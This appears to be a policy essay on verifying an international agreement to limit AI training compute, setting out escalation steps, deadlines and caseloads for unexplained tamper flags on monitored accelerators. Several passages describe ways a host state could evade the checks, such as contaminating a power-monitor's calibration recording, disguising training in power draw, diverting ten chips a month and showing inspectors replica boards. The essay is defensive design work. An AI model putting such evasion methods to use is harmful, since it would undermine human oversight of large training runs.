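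| 5. Formal challenge | Chemical weapons challenge inspections | A refused or incomplete visit, missing chips or signs of tampering | Access within 24 hours | A search of any relevant room | Both governments' leaders | A noncompliance finding and a penalty fixed in advance |

These deadlines are illustrative and suit a case that involves only a few chips. The clock starts with the flag, and the case moves to the next stage when a deadline passes, without a vote or a new request. State B therefore cannot gain extra time by sending an empty reply on the last day, as a state can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

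The affected chip also stays off until someone closes the case, and State A can check this from the power readings. At the rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100, 23 days of lost work on one chip come to about $1,100. Petrie and Aarne say an enclosure may hold anything from one chip to a whole rack. A rack of 72 chips would lose about $80,000 over the same period, so smaller enclosures would make false alarms cheaper.

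### What the logs can show

The log query only works if State B cannot edit the records after the flag, so some of them should come from instruments outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests one, a current probe owned by the auditor. It measures a single quantity millions of times a second, whereas the chip's own sensors measure several quantities but update only tens of times a second. If a chip went silent, the probe could show whether the current stopped at the moment of the flag or continued after the status messages ended. Continued current would be much harder to explain.

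Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check what a chip was doing. Software learned the electrical current patterns of one Nvidia H200 doing its declared work, which was inference (running a finished model) and idling. It then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within the inference, typically within three seconds, but raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little to establish a rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce about 270 a day, far more than the 14 silences a day expected from ordinary failures. The probe is therefore better for checking a chip that has already raised a flag than for raising flags.

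The monitor's readings also depend on how inspectors recorded the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. That innocent mistake is easy to notice, but a dishonest operator could cause a less obvious failure by running some training during the recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, and it raised no alarm on declared work that would have revealed the problem. A clean reading should therefore close a case only if inspectors supervised the recording.

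A power meter for the whole building is simpler to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but in no more than 13% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, it also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. State A could use the meter to tell whether the other chips in the hall were training, but equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and the meter cannot detect a chip that has left the building.

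State B will worry that all these records expose its companies' models and customers. Network monitoring offers a way to avoid this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices on the data centre's cables that compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. State A keeps the hashes and can later demand a check of the data behind them. In the *System overview* design, this check takes place inside State B's facility, and normally only the result leaves. If State B cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check, whereas a repeated calculation that gives a different result might only mean a fault.

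Even this can leak a little information. A monitoring device built by State A could fail on purpose, and each failure could carry one bit. If State A could trigger 500 false flags a month, it would receive 500 bits, or about 63 bytes. Baker and colleagues note that a large model's weights may take terabytes to encode, so nobody could steal a model this way. However, one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular military model is running. The *System overview* therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults, above which the faults would themselves be treated as suspicious. The same limit would stop State A from setting off alarms to harass State B.

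### The operator and the failed part

If the logs do not show what happened to the chip, the explanation will often have to come from someone at a private company that is not a party to the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the previous sections, allows large data centres to remain in private hands under monitoring. State B would therefore need a domestic law requiring operators to keep logs and parts and to answer questions on time, and State B would remain responsible if they did not.

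A company that fears a fine may try to hide an honest mistake. State B could avoid this by waiving penalties for accidental damage that the company reports within, say, 72 hours, the time the IAEA allows for a special report. Companies would also have a commercial reason to answer, because their chips stay off until they do.

Ten days should be long enough for most faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes failures in a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. Engineers traced one group of 37 interruptions to seven machines, and their investigations took between several hours and several days. An operator under this procedure would also need some extra time to assemble evidence that would convince a foreign government.

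The operator must also keep the failed part, but this rule should cover only parts from chips whose flags the logs could not explain. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, so keeping every failed part on site would soon disrupt maintenance.

State A could check early on that the part still exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that American officials should be able to name a chip by serial number and have the owner send it to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives on time was probably still in the country when the request came. State A could ask for the failed board in the same way, but the agreement would have to exempt the shipment from the two weeks' notice that the draft treaty requires for moving chips.

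A live video tour would be less disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the auditor choose the route and make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just issued. These steps make it harder to substitute AI-generated video.

An enclosure that wipes the chip's signing key also destroys evidence, because the key is the best proof of the chip's identity. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative, a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows marks of interference but does not disable anything. They consider it useful where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. Most cases under this procedure meet both conditions. However, a thief who extracted the key could keep sending false status messages until someone looked at the enclosure. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of verification methods,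 warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

### From the commission to a challenge

The commission's engineers can compare a doubtful case with earlier ones and have the part tested. They can also write rules for recurring faults, such as requiring technicians to give notice before they change a fan near a sensor. Without new evidence, neither side should be able to repeat a question the commission has closed. A counter-question would open a separate case with its own deadline. These two rules would have prevented much of the confusion over Navalny and the laboratories in Ukraine.

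The *System overview* calls for investigations that reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice. That probably isn't achievable, because some faults destroy the evidence of their own cause. But a chip is much easier to give up than a radar or a missile base. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. If the chip is present and the cause remains unknown, the commission could have the chip destroyed under supervision and close the case without blaming anyone. It should count such cases, since a cheat could otherwise escape blame this way repeatedly.

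If the commission cannot agree within ten days, inspectors visit. They should also make random visits, so that outsiders cannot take a visit as a sign that something is wrong. Each state would have a yearly quota of visits, as under the Open Skies Treaty, so a government that used them for harassment would have fewer left for real doubts.

The inspectors would count the chips, check their identifiers and look for modifications. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing the building's power use with what its declared chips should need, which could reveal undeclared chips. Checking labels alone is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the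 site's law firm. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on where they can and check the identity of the people showing them around.

Managed access would protect military and commercial work nearby. The draft treaty goes further by letting sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and less on foreign inspectors. This may be the only way to get military data centres into an agreement, but it would also make them the best place to hide tampering. State B could compensate by accepting shorter deadlines at those sites.

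A formal challenge is for cases in which the visit failed or found something serious. It needs no vote, and a yearly limit would guard against abuse. State A might still hesitate to make a public accusation, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention always have. But the hall that State B closed to inspectors would stay off, so State B could not keep using it while State A hesitated.

### How many flags lead to a visit

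Nobody has run such a procedure, so the caseload rests on two assumptions. The first is that there are 500 unexplained flags a month, each involving one chip. A fleet of about 115,000 accelerators would produce that many at the rate of silences in Lablup's cluster. The second assumption is that the log query closes 90% of cases, the operator's explanation closes 80% of the rest, and the commission closes 80% of those still open. The last column shows the results if the log query closes only 80%.

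| Cases still open | Log query closes 90% | Log query closes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 |
| After the log query | 50 | 100 |
| After the operator's explanation | 10 | 20 |
| After the commission | 2 | 4 |

The log query leaves twice as many cases open in the second column, so all later work doubles, including the visits. Letting twice as many cases through a later step would also double the visits, but the log query is the easiest step to improve because it needs no meetings or travel.

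The job on 32,000 chips gives a rough check on these figures. Its engineers could not identify the cause of 1.0% of interruptions. At that rate, five of the 500 tamper flags would reach a visit each month instead of two. Real tamper flags may be harder to explain than ordinary crashes, and the cases left unresolved after each step are likely to be the difficult ones. Closure rates at later steps could therefore be well below 80%.

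*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At the same rates, an agreement covering all of them would produce about 87,000 flags and 350 visits a month. That is 4,200 visits a year, more than the IAEA's entire field workload in 2024. Such an agreement would need either a very large inspectorate or a log query that closed far more than 90% of cases.

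### Why the deadline should depend on the number of chips

The ten-day deadline of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to every question, large or small. For chips, the parties can calculate how much harm a delay allows. Assume that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's rated speed. In a day it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, and dividing this by the length of the delay gives the number of chips needed. The last column of the table uses 10²² operations, the level above which the draft treaty requires advance approval for a training run.

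| Delay | Chips needed for 10²⁴ operations | Chips needed for 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2,900 | 29 |
| 5 days | 5,800 | 58 |
| 48 hours | 14,500 | 145 |

A single stolen chip would need about 79 years to complete the prohibited run, so State A can safely give State B ten days to explain what happened to it. If 2,900 chips went silent together, they could complete the run in those ten days. State A could not count on finding them by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones.

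The deadline should therefore shorten as the number of affected chips grows. One possible rule is that inspectors must arrive before those chips could have completed a tenth of the prohibited run. The time from flag to visit, in days, would then be at most

2,900 ÷ the number of affected chips.

The full timetable, which takes a little over 23 days to reach the end of the visit stage, would be acceptable for up to about 125 chips. A case with 290 chips would allow ten days, 580 chips would allow five, and 1,450 would allow only two. The larger cases would leave no time to complete the steps one after another, so the operator would have to give its explanation while the inspectors were travelling, much as under the test-ban treaty.

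State B could try to keep the longer deadline by presenting one large theft as many small cases. To prevent this, the rule should count the chips in all open cases together. With 500 flags a month and the closure rates assumed above, about 24 innocent cases would be open at any time if each used its full deadline, well below 125. A fleet of a million chips would have about 210, so the parties would need to count by site or improve the log query.

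The calculation assumes that the stolen chips start work as soon as the flag appears, run without interruption and have fast connections to each other. Thieves would need time to move and install the chips, so in this respect it overstates the danger. But it understates the danger if a thief disabled one sensor weeks before another tripped, or if State B already has undeclared chips that it can combine with the stolen ones. Faster chips would also reduce all the numbers in the table, so the parties should count chips in H100-equivalents and regularly revise the assumed speed. If researchers find more efficient training methods, a run well below 10²⁴ operations may produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

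The calculation applies only to chips that may be running. If State B can show that every affected chip is still in the building and has no power, a longer investigation does no harm, so an honest host should be able to earn extra time this way. A host that cannot say where the chips are should get no extra time.

### Ten chips a month

A state that cheats slowly could stay below every threshold. Suppose State B removes ten chips at the start of each month, reports them as faults and uses them at a secret site. The ten flags would be 2% of the monthly caseload. Yet State B would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in the fourteenth month, when the site had 140 chips.

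Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for repeated ambiguous violations, so that a state cannot build a serious violation out of small ones. The parties would first have to notice the repetition. Suppose the 50 flags a month that the parties cannot explain from the logs average five at each of ten sites. If faults occur independently, a given site would reach 12 or more by chance in about 0.5% of months, so this would happen at one of the ten sites about once every year and a half. Twelve flags at one site would therefore justify a closer look but not a penalty, especially since a bad batch of fans could also cause a cluster of faults.

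A physical count is more reliable than statistics here. IAEA inspectors sometimes respond to ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of a whole plant, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly but useful precedent. Under a chip agreement, every failed accelerator would have to be on a shelf or listed on a destruction certificate. If inspectors counted them every six months, a state that removed ten a month could complete only about a fifth of the prohibited run before the next count. The count would have to include identity checks, or State B could fill the shelves with replicas.

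### One flag, two endings

The silent accelerator from the opening example can now go through the whole procedure. The details are invented.

At two in the morning on 1 March, a sensor in the enclosure wall trips and the accelerator stops reporting. A log query, which takes four hours, shows that the current fell to zero within a second of the flag and that a technician had entered the hall with a work order for a fan. An open cabinet door blocked the camera for eleven minutes. These records are consistent with either an accident or a theft, so the case stays open.

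The operator replies on 9 March that the technician hit the enclosure with a fan bracket, took the dead board to a workshop in the same building and sealed it in a bag. It supplies the repair log, the serial number and photographs of a cut in the enclosure. State A's team notices that the bag was sealed 40 minutes after the board was removed, and rejects the explanation on 11 March.

In the commission, State B's engineers say the cut matches the bracket, while State A's engineers think it came from a tool. Tests on the enclosure are inconclusive. The ten days expire on 21 March, and a visit follows automatically.

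Inspectors arrive on 24 March. The label on the board is correct, but the enclosure has wiped the signing key, so the inspectors cannot verify the board's identity electronically. They ask to see the workshop and any other boards stored there. The host refuses because a defence contractor uses the room. State B now has to switch off the hall, and that evening State A makes a formal challenge. The inspectors enter the workshop the next day, after the host covers the contractor's benches with sheets.

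In the innocent version, they find the bracket in a scrap bin, with traces of the enclosure's coating on its edge. The chip's maker confirms from a physical identifier inside the chip that the board is genuine. The 40-minute gap turns out to be a meal break the technician didn't want to admit. State B switches the hall back on, and the commission writes a rule that boards must go into a sealed bag before they leave the cabinet. State B was right about the cause and had a lawful reason to protect the room, but the challenge was still unpleasant for it. It could have avoided the challenge by offering to cover the benches during the visit.

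In the guilty version, the board is a replica with a copied label. The workshop holds 40 more replicas, each from an earlier case that the parties had closed as a fault. State A reopens all the closed cases at the site, and State B faces a noncompliance finding and the agreed penalty. The accelerator that raised the flag had been gone for only 24 days and could have done almost no computing by itself. But if the other 40 had left at a steady rate over the previous year, they could have completed about a quarter of a prohibited run. The search proves that State B's records are false, but it does not show where the 41 accelerators are now. A cluster of that size is far too small for satellites to find reliably.
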